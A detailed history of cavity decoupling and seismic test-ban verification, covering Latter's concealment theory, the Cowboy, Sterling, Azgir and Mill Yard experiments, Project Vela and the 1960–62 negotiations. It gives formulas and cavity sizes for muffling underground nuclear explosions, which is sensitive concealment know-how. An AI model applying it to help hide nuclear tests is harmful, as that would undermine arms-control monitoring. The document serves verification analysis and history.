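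The group finished after 21 meetings with an agreed list of technical improvements and three separate national statements. When the delegates presented these to the diplomats on 19 December, Fedorov attacked the scientific integrity of the Americans, who were deeply upset. By then most of the American scientists had come to think that decoupling was a bigger problem than the Hardtack II data. Bethe and Albert Latter had presented the theory of decoupling at the same meetings, and the Americans could see no effective remedy for it.

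## Cavity decoupling: the theory and the experiments that tested it

The theory that Bethe and Latter presented in Geneva came from physicists at RAND, who had studied how a government might conceal an underground explosion at Edward Teller's suggestion. On 30 March 1959 Albert Latter and three colleagues, LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan, published *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*. They calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would send out seismic waves up to 300 times weaker than the same bomb packed tightly in rock. Barth points out that, if they were right, the Geneva network would miss an explosion 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

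Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, wrote in his memoirs that decoupling was "a bizarre concept, contrived as part of a campaign to oppose any test ban". Lynn Sykes, a seismologist who supports a test ban, quotes the remark with approval in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate* (2000). Killian may have been right about the campaign, but the theory could still be correct, and Bethe, who wanted a ban, thought it was.

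### How a cavity weakens the signal

Rock is elastic under a moderate load, so it deforms slightly and springs back when the load is gone. Under a heavier load it cracks, crushes or flows, and the change is permanent. A bomb packed tightly in rock permanently deforms everything around it out to a distance called the elastic radius. The damaged region then acts as one large source, pushing outward on the rock beyond.

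In a large cavity, most of the energy goes into heating the gas instead. The pressure jumps to 50 to 100 times atmospheric pressure and pushes the wall outward a little. If the cavity is big enough, the surrounding rock stays elastic, so the explosion displaces far less of it. The push on the wall still sends out a seismic wave, so decoupling shrinks the signal but doesn't eliminate it.

The physicist Donald Larson worked through the mathematics at the Livermore laboratory. For a spherical cavity, Larson (1979), in *Spherical Wave Propagation in Elastic Media and Its Application to Energy Coupling*, gives the sustained pressure as

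P = 3ΓW / (4πa³)

where W is the energy of the explosion, a is the radius of the cavity and Γ is a constant that depends on the gas. Far from the explosion, the strength of the low-frequency waves is proportional to

Pa³ / (μcr)

where μ measures the stiffness of the rock, c is the speed of the waves and r is the distance. Putting the first formula into the second makes the radius cancel out and leaves a signal proportional to W / (μcr). Doubling the yield thus doubles the signal. Enlarging the cavity makes no difference once the rock is elastic, because the gas then pushes less hard but on a larger wall.

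This limits the decoupling factor, which is how many times weaker an explosion's signal is than that of a coupled explosion of the same yield. Seismologists call an explosion fully decoupled when its factor reaches that limit, and overdriven when it is so big for its cavity that the wall deforms permanently and the factor drops.

Real cavities behave less simply than the formula assumes, because shock waves bounce back and forth through the gas and strike the wall in brief spikes of pressure. Larson, drawing partly on measurements in salt, modelled the first spike as about 20 times the sustained pressure. These spikes mainly add high frequencies to the signal, but they can also strain the wall beyond its elastic limit when the sustained pressure would not.

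### How large the cavity must be

Rock is strong when something squeezes it and weak when something pulls it apart. Deep underground, the weight of the overlying rock squeezes the wall of a cavity from all sides. Gas pressure works against that squeeze, and if it is too high, the rock goes into tension and cracks open. Latter therefore proposed that the pressure on the wall should be no more than half the pressure of the overlying rock:

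P ≤ 0.5 ρgh

where ρ is the average density of the rock, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the depth. This is the Latter criterion.

Combined with the formula for gas pressure, it gives the size of cavity needed for 1 kt in salt at a depth of 900 metres. If the density is 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the overlying rock exerts about 19.4 megapascals, and half of that is 9.7 megapascals, or 96 times atmospheric pressure. One kiloton is 4.18 × 10¹² joules. The remaining quantity, Γ, is harder to pin down for very hot gas, but an estimate by American scientists in 1959, that 1 kt would produce 50 atmospheres in a cavity of 150,000 cubic metres, implies a value of about 0.18. The volume is then

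V = ΓW / P = (0.18 × 4.18 × 10¹²) / (9.7 × 10⁶) ≈ 78,000 cubic metres

which is a sphere about 26 metres in radius. The answer is not very sensitive to the assumptions, because the radius depends on the cube root of the volume. Raising Γ to 0.25 would add only 3 metres.

The same calculation for a depth of one kilometre gives 70,000 cubic metres, the volume that Latter (1960) specified for that depth in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a cavity radius of at least 25 metres for 1 kt in salt, based on a nuclear test, and perhaps 20 metres in granite. The smaller figure is based on the assumption that granite can bear more pressure than salt, which some experts doubted even in 1988. The National Research Council cites a 2009 study that found nearly the same radius for both. Increasing the radius from 20 to 25 metres nearly doubles the volume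 of rock that a tester must remove.

The cavity volume needed for decoupling is proportional to the explosion's yield, so the radius grows with the cube root of the yield. An explosion eight times as powerful needs a cavity twice as wide.

| Yield | Radius in salt | Volume in salt | Radius in granite, if 20 m is enough for 1 kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 25 m | 65,000 m³ | 20 m |
| 5 kt | 43 m | 330,000 m³ | 34 m |
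| 10 kt | 54 m | 650,000 m³ | 43 m |
| 70 kt | 103 m | 4.6 million m³ | 82 m |

A cavity to decouple a 5 kt explosion in salt would be 86 metres across, large enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. The National Research Council gives 73 metres for the same yield, which is inconsistent with the 25-metre radius it gives for 1 kt.

A cavity at half the depth needs twice the volume, because the criterion allows only half the pressure. A tester would therefore prefer a deep cavity, but salt flows slowly under load, and a large empty cavity much below one kilometre gradually closes. Cavities can survive at greater depths if brine, oil or compressed gas supports the walls, but a cavity full of liquid does not muffle an explosion.

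### Why the factor falls at high frequencies

A decoupling factor of 70 or 300 describes only low-frequency waves. Every explosion has a corner frequency, above which its signal weakens rapidly, and larger sources have lower corner frequencies. A coupled explosion, with its wide zone of damaged rock, is a larger source than a cavity explosion of the same yield. Calculations reproduced by the National Research Council put the corner frequency of a 10 kt explosion at about 2 hertz (cycles per second) when it is coupled and 12.5 hertz when it is fully decoupled. Between those frequencies, only the coupled signal weakens rapidly as frequency rises, so the decoupling factor falls, in this example from about 70 to about 15 at 10 hertz.

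Estimates for a 1 kt explosion agree that the decoupling factor falls at higher frequencies but disagree on how much. The Office of Technology Assessment scaled up measurements from a nuclear test in salt and found that the factor begins to fall at 6 to 8 hertz and is about 7 at 20 hertz. On the calculated curves, the factor is 30 at 15 hertz and 10 at 25 hertz. The measurements are doubtful above 20 hertz because the instruments could not reliably record both the strong and the weak parts of the signal.

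Decoupled tests are easier to detect from nearby stations. Stations within a few hundred kilometres can record frequencies of 10 or 20 hertz, which a cavity muffles much less than the low frequencies that mainly reach distant stations.

### How scientists received the theory in 1959

American scientists examined decoupling before the RAND report appeared. Killian had appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under Lloyd Berkner, and it discussed concealment on 5 and 6 March 1959. Its members included Bethe, Latter, Romney and Tukey. The panel thought a cavity could probably reduce an explosion's apparent yield about tenfold, a conclusion Richards and Zavales describe as less pessimistic than Latter's.

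In the report that Berkner sent to the White House in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* (1959), the panel wrote that decoupling could reduce the seismic signal by "a factor of ten or more" and that a much greater reduction was possible in principle. The technical appendix gives a calculated factor of about 700, which would make a 3.5-megaton explosion look like a 5-kiloton one. The panel had some evidence for the factor of ten, but not for the larger one. Two of the Hardtack II explosions, Evans and Tamalpais, had similar yields, but Evans produced a signal ten times weaker even though nobody had tried to muffle it.

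The panel acknowledged gaps in the theory. It did not know how much pressure rock could bear before it stopped behaving elastically, and it called itself "entirely ignorant" about how often cracks occur in rock. The heat might strip material from the wall, and the recoil would strengthen the signal. To limit shocks in the gas, the panel suggested filling the cavity with hydrogen or thinning the air, so that most of the energy would reach the wall as radiation. It also noticed a paradox it could not explain: the predicted signal was about 30 times weaker than the ground shock observed from explosions of the same yield in the open air.

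Berkner's panel estimated that digging a million-cubic-metre cavity in salt, large enough to decouple an explosion of about 7 kt at a cautious pressure of 50 atmospheres, would take six months to a year and cost between 4 and 7 million dollars. The panel wanted a series of experiments that began with chemical explosives and led up to full-scale nuclear tests, because it thought only a nuclear explosion could settle the matter.

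Nobody had tested decoupling with a nuclear explosion when Technical Working Group 2 met in November. Bethe had changed his mind since 1958 and defended the theory alongside Latter. Bethe recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", which implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to get around it. Verifying a treaty, however, requires knowing how others might break it.

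Fedorov at first refused to discuss the theory. When the Americans insisted, the seismologist Konstantin Goubkin argued that a large cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that it might even strengthen it. Fedorov also attacked Latter personally, asking whether a man who had written a book with Teller opposing a test ban had come to help end testing or to prevent that.

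Sadovsky's idea had some basis. The Office of Technology Assessment later published a curve showing that a small cavity strengthens the signal, because less of the explosion's energy goes into melting rock. For 1 kt, the signal is strongest when the cavity is about 2 metres in radius. It falls below that of a coupled explosion beyond about 4 metres, and it halves at about 6 metres. But Latter and Bethe meant cavities several times wider, for which the theory predicts a large reduction.

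Barth writes that the Soviet scientists dismissed the theory as speculation and an act of faith. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet scientists accepted it in principle after several meetings but said that nobody had shown it could work in practice. The two accounts may describe different stages of the argument. The practical objection was fair in December 1959, although results the British delegation had brought from small TNT explosions in cavities seemed to support the theory.

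Within months came a larger claim. Teller and Latter told Congress in 1960 that lining a cavity with a heat-absorbing material such as carbon could raise the decoupling factor to 2,000. Sykes reports that very small nuclear explosions in Nevada later showed this gain was impossible. Teller also told Congress that he expected concealment to keep improving faster than detection, while Bethe expected the opposite.

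### Chemical explosions in salt and limestone

Only a handful of experiments have measured how well cavities work.

| Test | Date | Rock | Explosive | Cavity | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy | December 1959 to March 1960 | Salt | Chemical, 9 to 900 kg | Spheres of 1.8 and 4.6 m radius | 100 to 120 at first, about 70 after correction |
| Kirghizia | Summer 1960 | Limestone | Chemical, 0.1 to 6 tons | Spheres of 1.8 to 4.9 m radius and two long chambers | About 25 |
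| Sterling | 1966 | Salt | Nuclear, 0.38 kt | 17 m radius | 72 |
| Azgir | 29 March 1976 | Salt | Nuclear, 8 to 10 kt | 37 m average radius | 12 to 15 |
| Mill Yard | 1985 | Tuff | Nuclear, 0.02 kt | Hemisphere of 11 m radius | Disputed |

The United States first tested decoupling in Project Cowboy, in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. The project's report, *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Cavities*, covers December 1959 to March 1960, and Latter described the tests as complete on 16 March 1960. Later accounts give dates of 1959, 1960 and 1961. The experimenters fired eight charges in two spherical cavities about 240 metres down and nine tamped charges for comparison.

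The theory had predicted a factor of 132 for these conditions. Latter reported about 120, while *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* (1961), an analysis from the Livermore laboratory, gave 100. These results confirmed that decoupling works but overstated its effect. Chemical explosives release their energy less efficiently in a large cavity than when rock surrounds them, so part of the apparent reduction in the seismic signal came from a weaker explosion. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, correcting for this lowered the factor to about 70.

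In 1960 Latter still considered 300 the best estimate of the decoupling factor, because it compared a cavity explosion in salt with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff, the rock of the Rainier test, while Cowboy compared cavity and tamped explosions that were both in salt. To reconcile the numbers, he inferred that a tamped explosion in salt produces waves two or three times weaker than one in tuff. Later evidence suggests the opposite. *Underground nuclear explosions at Azgir, Kazakhstan*, a technical report on Soviet tests, ranks salt among the best rocks for generating seismic waves. Its formula gives magnitude 4.4 for 1 kt in salt, compared with the 3.9 that seismologists later found for wet tuff in Nevada. Some of that difference may come from the ground the waves crossed on their way to the stations, but the comparison doesn't support Latter's inference.

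Latter thought the most surprising result was that decoupling still worked in cavities that were too small. He and others had supposed that it might fail altogether once the wall stopped behaving elastically. When the experimenters fired a 450-kilogram charge in the smaller sphere, the pressures were about 15 times too high for the elastic condition, but the decoupling factor fell only from 120 to 30. The cavity suffered so little damage that they reused it for a charge twice as large, and the factor fell again, by about half. Latter concluded that a tester could explode 20 kt in a cavity built for 1 or 2 kt without the Geneva network detecting it. He also argued that a nuclear explosion would, if anything, decouple better than a chemical one.

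Soviet scientists ran their own tests in the summer of 1960, a few months after their colleagues had disputed the theory in Geneva. They fired 10 tamped and 12 decoupled charges at a depth of about 290 metres in a uranium mine in Kirghizia, now Kyrgyzstan. Detailed results reached Western researchers only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists published them and worked with an American research company to analyse them in *Further Studies of the Seismic Characteristics of Russian Explosions in Cavities* (Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, 1996).

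The tests supported the prediction that extra space does not help. After adjusting for yield, Murphy and colleagues found that the ground motion stayed within about 25 percent of the average, even though the largest cavity, relative to its charge, was four times as wide as the smallest. Shape also made little difference. A chamber 12 metres long and 1 or 2 metres across worked about as well as a sphere of the same volume, which would help a tester because tunnels are easier to dig than spheres.

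But the muffling was weaker than in salt. The decoupling factor was about 25 for a one-ton charge in the centre of a sphere and about 10 for a charge one metre from the wall. The figure of 25 is based on a single usable recording of the cavity explosion. An earlier version of the same analysis had given 50, before the researchers found a calibration error.

### Salmon and Sterling

Seven years passed between the Berkner panel's request for nuclear experiments and the first large one, partly for diplomatic reasons. The United States planned some small nuclear explosions for seismic research but postponed them because negotiators in Geneva could not agree on safeguards to stop either side from using such tests to develop weapons. Money was also a factor. The panel had proposed spending $12 million a year for two years on chemical and nuclear explosions for monitoring research. According to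 the National Research Council, decoupling never ranked high enough to win funding for nuclear tests except at very small yields.

Project Dribble, in a salt dome in Mississippi, was the experiment that finally went ahead. In 1964 scientists set off Salmon, a 5.3 kt coupled explosion at a depth of 828 metres. It melted and pushed aside enough salt to leave a stable cavity about 17 metres in radius. In 1966 they exploded Sterling, a 0.38 kt device, inside that cavity. Seismologists could then estimate how much the cavity had muffled Sterling by scaling Salmon's signal down to Sterling's yield and comparing the two.

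The Sterling test had a decoupling factor of 72 ± 8, whereas calculations just before the test had given about 125. Sterling is the only nuclear explosion known to have come close to full decoupling, so it is the source of the factor of 70 used throughout the later debate.

The experiment was an imperfect test of the theory because the cavity pressure was 1.8 times the limit set by the Latter criterion. But two scientists who re-examined the data in 1990 concluded that a larger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor much above 70. They also found that the salt had behaved inelastically as far as 80 metres from the explosion, nearly five times the radius of the cavity. The criterion therefore seems somewhat too strict as a guide to cavity size, and the assumption of a purely elastic wall seems too simple.

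The Salmon explosion, which created the cavity, was 14 times as powerful as the one later set off inside it. A tester who wanted to hide 1 kt this way would first have to set off at least 14 kt, which seismometers around the world would detect.

### The Azgir explosion

The Soviet Union carried out the largest known cavity test on 29 March 1976, when it exploded a device of 8 to 10 kt in a salt cavity at Azgir in western Kazakhstan. A coupled explosion of 64 kt on 22 December 1971 had left the cavity, which was 74 metres across. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* gives the cavity's depth as 987 metres. *Peaceful nuclear explosions at Azgir Test Site*, a presentation at a CTBTO conference in 2025, counts the 1971 explosion among 17 in the salt there between 1966 and 1979, which engineers used to study the creation of underground cavities.

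By the rule of 25 metres for 1 kt, the Azgir cavity could fully decouple about 3 kt. The explosion was two and a half to three times that size, so it was only partially decoupled. Stations across Europe and Asia and some in Canada recorded it, and the National Research Council notes that news reports promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

The 1971 explosion registered magnitude 6.06. If magnitude rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in yield, a coupled explosion of 8 to 10 kt at the same place should register about 5.2. The 1976 explosion registered 4.06, which implies a muffling factor of 12 to 15. The formula in *Underground nuclear explosions at Azgir, Kazakhstan* gives 13 to 16. In that formula, magnitude rises more slowly with yield, and scaling down the 1971 magnitude at that slower rate would raise the factor to about 20. All of these estimates are well below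 the 50 to 65 that computer models adjusted to match Sterling had predicted.

Azgir also undermines Latter's conclusion that an overdriven cavity loses its effect only gradually. At Cowboy, a charge about 15 times too large for its cavity still achieved a decoupling factor of about 30. At Azgir, a nuclear explosion no more than about three times too large achieved half that. The National Research Council found that in salt the factor falls steeply once the gas pressure exceeds the pressure of the overlying rock. It suspects that the models fail because salt around a real cavity, particularly one already damaged by a nuclear shock, behaves differently from laboratory samples. A steep drop makes cheating riskier, because a device that releases slightly more energy than planned could produce a much stronger signal than expected.

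Six other explosions at Azgir, of 0.01 to 0.5 kt, took place in a cavity full of water. Sykes reports that they were well coupled and that stations outside the Soviet Union detected all of them, although Western analysts had suspected that they were also tests of decoupling.

### Mill Yard and hard rock

In 1985 the United States tested decoupling in a different rock with Mill Yard, an explosion of only 0.02 kt in a hemispherical chamber in soft Nevada tuff. The Office of Technology Assessment put Mill Yard's decoupling factor at 70, the same as Sterling's, and treated the agreement as good evidence for that number. The National Research Council considers the factor uncertain.

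The later judgement seems sounder, partly for reasons that the Office of Technology Assessment itself gives in its discussion of high frequencies. The coupled explosion used for comparison, Diamond Beech, was about 100 times as powerful as Mill Yard and took place elsewhere on the test site, and the instruments were close to the explosions. A small error in scaling across such a difference in yield could change the decoupling factor considerably. Mill Yard's cavity was also much smaller than those under debate. Fully decoupling 1 kt in the same kind of rock would take a sphere about 40 metres in radius, with 96 times the volume.

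No country is known to have tested a decoupled nuclear device in hard rock such as granite, although hard rock is far more common than thick salt. The evidence comes from chemical explosions of a few pounds to about 10 tons, which have given decoupling factors of 20 to 40. Tests in a limestone mine near Magdalena, New Mexico, gave factors from 10 to 70, but the chambers were open to the mine, so gas escaped during the explosions.

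According to Larson's formula, a cavity in granite should transmit a signal only about a third as strong as one in salt, because granite is stiffer and carries waves faster. But that calculation assumes unbroken rock, and hard rock usually contains joints and faults every few metres or tens of metres. A chamber for a charge of a few tons may cross only a few of them, while a chamber for 1 kt would cross many. Sykes argues that this makes it unsafe to extrapolate from the chemical explosions to a militarily useful test, which would need a chamber with about 1,000 times the volume.

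### Why 70 kilotons does not become one

During the US Senate's 1999 debate on the comprehensive treaty, Senator Trent Lott said that decoupling could make a 70 kt test look like a 1 kt test, which the monitoring system would miss. His claim relied on applying the factor of 70 from Sterling to an explosion 184 times as powerful as Sterling.

To get the same muffling, a tester would need a cavity with 184 times the volume of Sterling's, or more to meet the Latter criterion. It would be a sphere roughly 100 metres in radius, about a kilometre underground, holding about 4 million cubic metres of air. Making it with a bomb, as at Salmon, would take an explosion of nearly a megaton. The largest cavities in the Soviet literature, which engineers made by dissolving salt with water, held about 1 million cubic metres. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a spherical, air-filled cavity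 of that volume could decouple about 14 kt, but the actual cavities were long, irregular and full of brine.

A tester could put 70 kt into a smaller cavity and accept a lower decoupling factor. In a cavity suited to 14 kt, the explosion would be five times too large and more heavily overdriven than the one at Azgir. Even if the decoupling factor were as high as at Azgir, the seismic signal would look like that of a 5 or 6 kt explosion.

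The last part of the claim is also wrong, because the international network can confidently detect a coupled explosion of 1 kt. The National Research Council reports general agreement that decoupling is impractical above 10 kt, citing the intelligence scientist Larry Turnbull, whose remarks Lott had used in his speech. Sterling supports the more modest claim that a 0.38 kt explosion in salt can look like one of about 5 tons. Explosions of 1 to 10 kt are the ones worth arguing about, because they would look like explosions of about 14 to 140 tons if the same factor holds at larger yields.

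### What the experiments leave uncertain

Nobody has shown that a factor of 70 is possible for an explosion of 1 kt or more. The only nuclear decoupling test above that yield, at Azgir, was overdriven, and the computer models that match Sterling do not match Azgir. A 1993 paper by two of the scientists who built such models is subtitled "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!" The decoupling factor measured at Azgir is also uncertain. Stations between 785 and 2,760 kilometres away gave fairly consistent results, while measurements within 110 kilometres varied much more, though they too fell well below the predictions.

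Both large nuclear tests also used cavities made by earlier nuclear explosions. A secret tester today would probably need a large cavity dug or dissolved in salt, and no country is known to have exploded a nuclear device in one. The salt around such a cavity might be stronger than the salt at Azgir because it would not have gone through a nuclear shock, but water might equally have weakened it. Besides muffling the seismic signal, the tester would have to build the cavity in secret and keep radioactive gas from leaking out.

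Researchers do not know how to convert results from chemical explosions in hard rock into a decoupling factor for nuclear ones. Chemical charges produce more gas and a different pattern of shocks, and the Cowboy correction shows how much this can distort a result. The decoupling factor at high frequencies, which determines how much an extra station close to a suspected site would help, is also uncertain. The United States returned to the subject with an experiment in September 2026.

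These gaps affect a cheater and a monitor differently. Murphy and colleagues considered decoupling the greatest challenge to monitoring a comprehensive ban, because nobody could confidently predict its effects outside the conditions already tested. The National Research Council thought that governments monitoring hard rock should allow for a decoupling factor as high as 40, while a cheater worried about being caught should count on no more than 10 to 20 and keep its explosions below half a kiloton.

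## Project Vela and the negotiations of 1960 to 1963

At the end of 1959, the scientists in Geneva were still arguing over a handful of explosions at one American site. The United States then began to spend heavily on seismology, and within three years researchers had answered several of the disputed questions. Negotiations continued during this research, which strengthened the case for a ban in some respects and weakened it in others.

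### The Berkner Panel's programme

In January 1959, two months before it turned to decoupling, Lloyd Berkner's Panel on Seismic Improvement looked for ways to make up for the discouraging Hardtack II data. It had to improve the Geneva experts' network without adding manned posts. According to the *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* (1959), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the panel reviewed thirteen techniques and thought four were promising and feasible with existing technology.

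The panel wanted to enlarge the array at each control post from ten seismometers to a hundred. If the noise at each seismometer were independent of the noise at the others, this would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2. The panel expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, presumably because seismometers within a square three kilometres wide pick up some of the same noise.

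The panel also suggested placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart between the posts in earthquake regions. Each manned post would need about 35 of them, and the equipment alone would cost $10,000 to $30,000 per station. Richards and Zavales report that by March the panel estimated these stations could identify 98 percent of events equivalent to 1 kt. Seismometers in boreholes several thousand feet deep might make weak signals ten times easier to detect. The fourth technique was studying surface waves, which the experts of 1958 had largely neglected. The panel cautiously estimated that surface waves could be used to identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more.

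Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. The panel recommended about $18 million a year for research and instruments, plus money for test explosions. In September 1959 the Defense Department gave the work to its Advanced Research Projects Agency, where it became Project Vela. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. That is nearly $20 million a year, roughly what the panel had recommended and close to thirty times the pre-1960 level.

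Vela Uniform was the part of the project that dealt with underground explosions. *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the time, describes the program's aim as a marked improvement in detection within two to three years.

### The worldwide standard network

In 1959, seismologists could not easily compare recordings from different countries. Most observatories had no properly calibrated instruments, according to the National Academies, and each kept its own paper records, which outsiders rarely saw. The Berkner Panel therefore wanted modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations around the world.

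The US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a government mapping agency, carried out the plan with Defense Department money. It gave observatories identical seismographs, which recorded continuously on photographic paper. The first began operating in 1961, and 52 were in place by 1962. Richards and Zavales say the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network eventually had about 125 stations, while *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* gives a peak of about 115 in the early 1970s, spread over most of the non-communist world.

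According to *Seismograph Diplomacy*, a study of the project, the United States presented the network to host countries as an advance in basic science without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. The recordings did advance science, by helping establish the theory of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes by the movement of large pieces of the Earth's outer shell.

Vela also paid for seven small arrays in the United States, built to the design that the Geneva experts had recommended. The first, at Fort Sill in Oklahoma, seemed able to detect events of magnitude 4 from more than 2,000 miles (3,200 kilometres) away. American scientists equated that magnitude with about 1 kt, but they did not expect to identify events reliably below the equivalent of about 5 kt.

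### The magnitude 4.75 proposal

On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere, tests under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. Smaller underground tests, the hardest part of the problem, would remain legal while the three nuclear powers worked together on ways to lower the limit.

The proposal also changed the American position on inspections. Western negotiators had wanted technical criteria to trigger an inspection automatically, but they now accepted an annual quota, probably 30 percent of unidentified events. They expected about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which implies about 67 unidentified events there. They thought the quota would be enough to deter cheating. If inspectors chose events at random, they would have a 30 percent chance of visiting the site of any one secret test and an 83 percent chance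 of visiting at least one of five. But those figures assume that the network had detected each test, and a visit would still have to turn up evidence.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, at first rejected a partial ban. On 19 March he accepted the limit of 4.75 and the joint research, on condition that all three countries also stopped smaller underground tests. He offered no quota of inspections.

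American experts still thought that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to 19 or 20 kt. The yield was later found to be 10 kt in Nevada's wet tuff and 2.5 kt at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union would soon begin testing underground. The treaty would therefore have limited Soviet tests at that site to about a quarter of the yield permitted in Nevada. The Soviet Union could have regained some of the difference by testing in softer ground, but neither delegation knew in 1960 how unequal the limit was.

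On 3 March 1960 Soviet engineers fired a single underground charge of 660 tons of TNT in Kirghizia. Soviet officials told the Americans that its seismic waves matched those of a 5 kt explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. Albert Latter, the RAND physicist who had proposed decoupling, did not accept this because "they have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales would now expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5, so the Soviet report was probably right. Latter's demand for data was reasonable, but the claim deserved a test because it meant that Soviet explosions might be much easier to detect than American ones.

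The joint research soon stalled over safeguards against using Vela's nuclear explosions to develop weapons. The Soviets had some grounds for suspicion, because the Pentagon was planning to study weapons effects during the same explosions.

The delegations also disagreed about where to put control posts. In May 1960 the United States proposed 47 for the first phase, including 21 in the Soviet Union. The Soviet delegates wanted 68, with 15 on their own territory and many more in the southern hemisphere, where the Western powers often tested. A Pentagon study estimated that installing the 21 posts in the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion, partly because the estimate included large airfields and icebreakers. Officials abandoned it a few weeks later.

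When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, his negotiators kept the magnitude limit and the demand for 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. On 28 August Arthur Dean, the new American negotiator, offered to drop the limit in return for more control posts or inspections. Two days later the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing.

On 11 October 1961 the Soviet Union carried out its first underground nuclear test, at Semipalatinsk. Its magnitude was about 4.8, almost exactly at the proposed limit. Six stations of the unfinished standard network and one in Sweden detected the test, and seismologists apparently identified it as a nuclear explosion. Few people in the West heard of it, and until the 1980s most lists named a larger test in February 1962 as the first Soviet underground test.

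### Gnome and the early results of Vela

On 10 December 1961, the United States exploded a 3 kt device called Gnome in salt about 350 metres below the surface in New Mexico. The Cowboy experiments had led American scientists to expect that a tamped explosion in salt would produce a signal about 40 percent as strong as one of the same yield in tuff. Gnome's signal should therefore have been roughly a quarter as strong as that of Logan, the 5 kt explosion in Nevada tuff. Instead it was significantly stronger than Logan's, and stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it.

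This was the first clear evidence the Americans had that the link between magnitude and yield varies greatly from place to place. A government that used a formula from Nevada could therefore misjudge the yield of tests elsewhere.

Gnome also exposed a weakness in locating events. Seismologists need to know how fast a wave travelled to work out where it started, and they had assumed that speeds in the Earth's crust were much the same everywhere. The recordings from Gnome showed that speeds varied from place to place. The true site lay outside the 200 square kilometres surrounding the calculated position, the largest area the Soviet Union had proposed to open to an inspection. The calculated depth was about 130 kilometres. Under Soviet criteria from February 1960, any event deeper than 60 kilometres was exempt from inspection, so a nuclear explosion near the surface would have passed as an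 earthquake.

Seismologists could correct such errors once they had recorded an explosion at a known place and time in the same region, but they had no such recordings for most of the Soviet Union. Gnome thus made detection look easier than expected but inspection harder, and it led many people to lose confidence in seismic verification.

Other results from Vela were more encouraging. Borehole seismometers improved the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of five to ten, close to what the Berkner Panel had hoped for. New ways of filtering array data gave further gains, and seismometers worked on the ocean floor. In May 1962 several standard stations recorded a French underground test in Algeria. These stations lay beyond the shadow zone, where signals are weak, so the result supported the idea that large tests could be monitored from outside the testing country.

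Seismologists also lowered their estimates of how many earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The earlier estimates relied on records from only two years, 1932 and 1936. With newer and better data, the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 a year to about 40, and the estimate for those above magnitude 4.0 from 600 to 170. Analysts would therefore have far fewer natural events to tell apart from explosions.

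The most troublesome finding was that an explosion in alluvium, the loose sand and gravel that rivers deposit, produced a signal only a seventh as strong as one in tuff and a fourteenth as strong as one in granite. A tester could get much of that reduction without digging a large cavity. But the ground above would probably collapse into a crater that satellites or aircraft could see, and deposits thick enough to contain a large explosion do not exist everywhere. Scientists also found that an explosion could send much stronger waves in some directions than in others, which made estimates from a few stations less reliable.

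### The American review of 1962

The Pentagon released the new findings in July 1962, before the government had decided what to do about them. Dean told reporters at Geneva airport on 14 July that international stations inside the Soviet Union might no longer be necessary. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Washington reminded him the same day that it had not decided to give up those stations or reduce the number of inspections.

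*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali 2001) transcribes a White House meeting on 1 August at which Kennedy and his advisers discussed how far to change their position. The existing plan required 180 control stations worldwide, including 19 on Soviet soil. Dean described a replacement with about 80 stations, of which roughly 25 would be seismic and the rest would detect sound in the air or radio pulses. He said the old system would cost $3 billion to build and half a billion a year to run, and would need a staff of 35,000, although another adviser warned that these numbers had never been firm. The new network would be quicker to build but slightly worse at identifying explosions inside the Soviet Union.

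Kennedy said he understood that Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, would accept six inspections a year instead of the 12 to 20 that the United States then demanded. He doubted that the Soviet Union would risk being caught by even six inspections for the sake of small underground tests that would teach it little. John McCloy, a former disarmament adviser, replied that small gains could add up if one country tested in secret year after year while the other kept its promise. Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense, recalled that the experts' findings of 1958 had proved unreliable and insisted that there had been "no scientific breakthrough".

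McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked McCloy whether he would still demand inspections if seismologists could one day do without them. McCloy said the important thing was to know whether the other side cheated. But he also wanted to establish inspection as part of disarmament generally, and he saw a Soviet refusal to accept it under a test ban as an obstacle to later agreements on other weapons. Better seismometers could reduce the need for inspections under a test ban without setting a precedent for inspecting missiles or bombers.

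John McCone, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency, pointed out another difficulty. The government had started Vela to find out whether better technology could lower or remove the magnitude limit. In the spring of 1962 it had removed the limit anyway, and it now wanted to use that technology to shrink the network.

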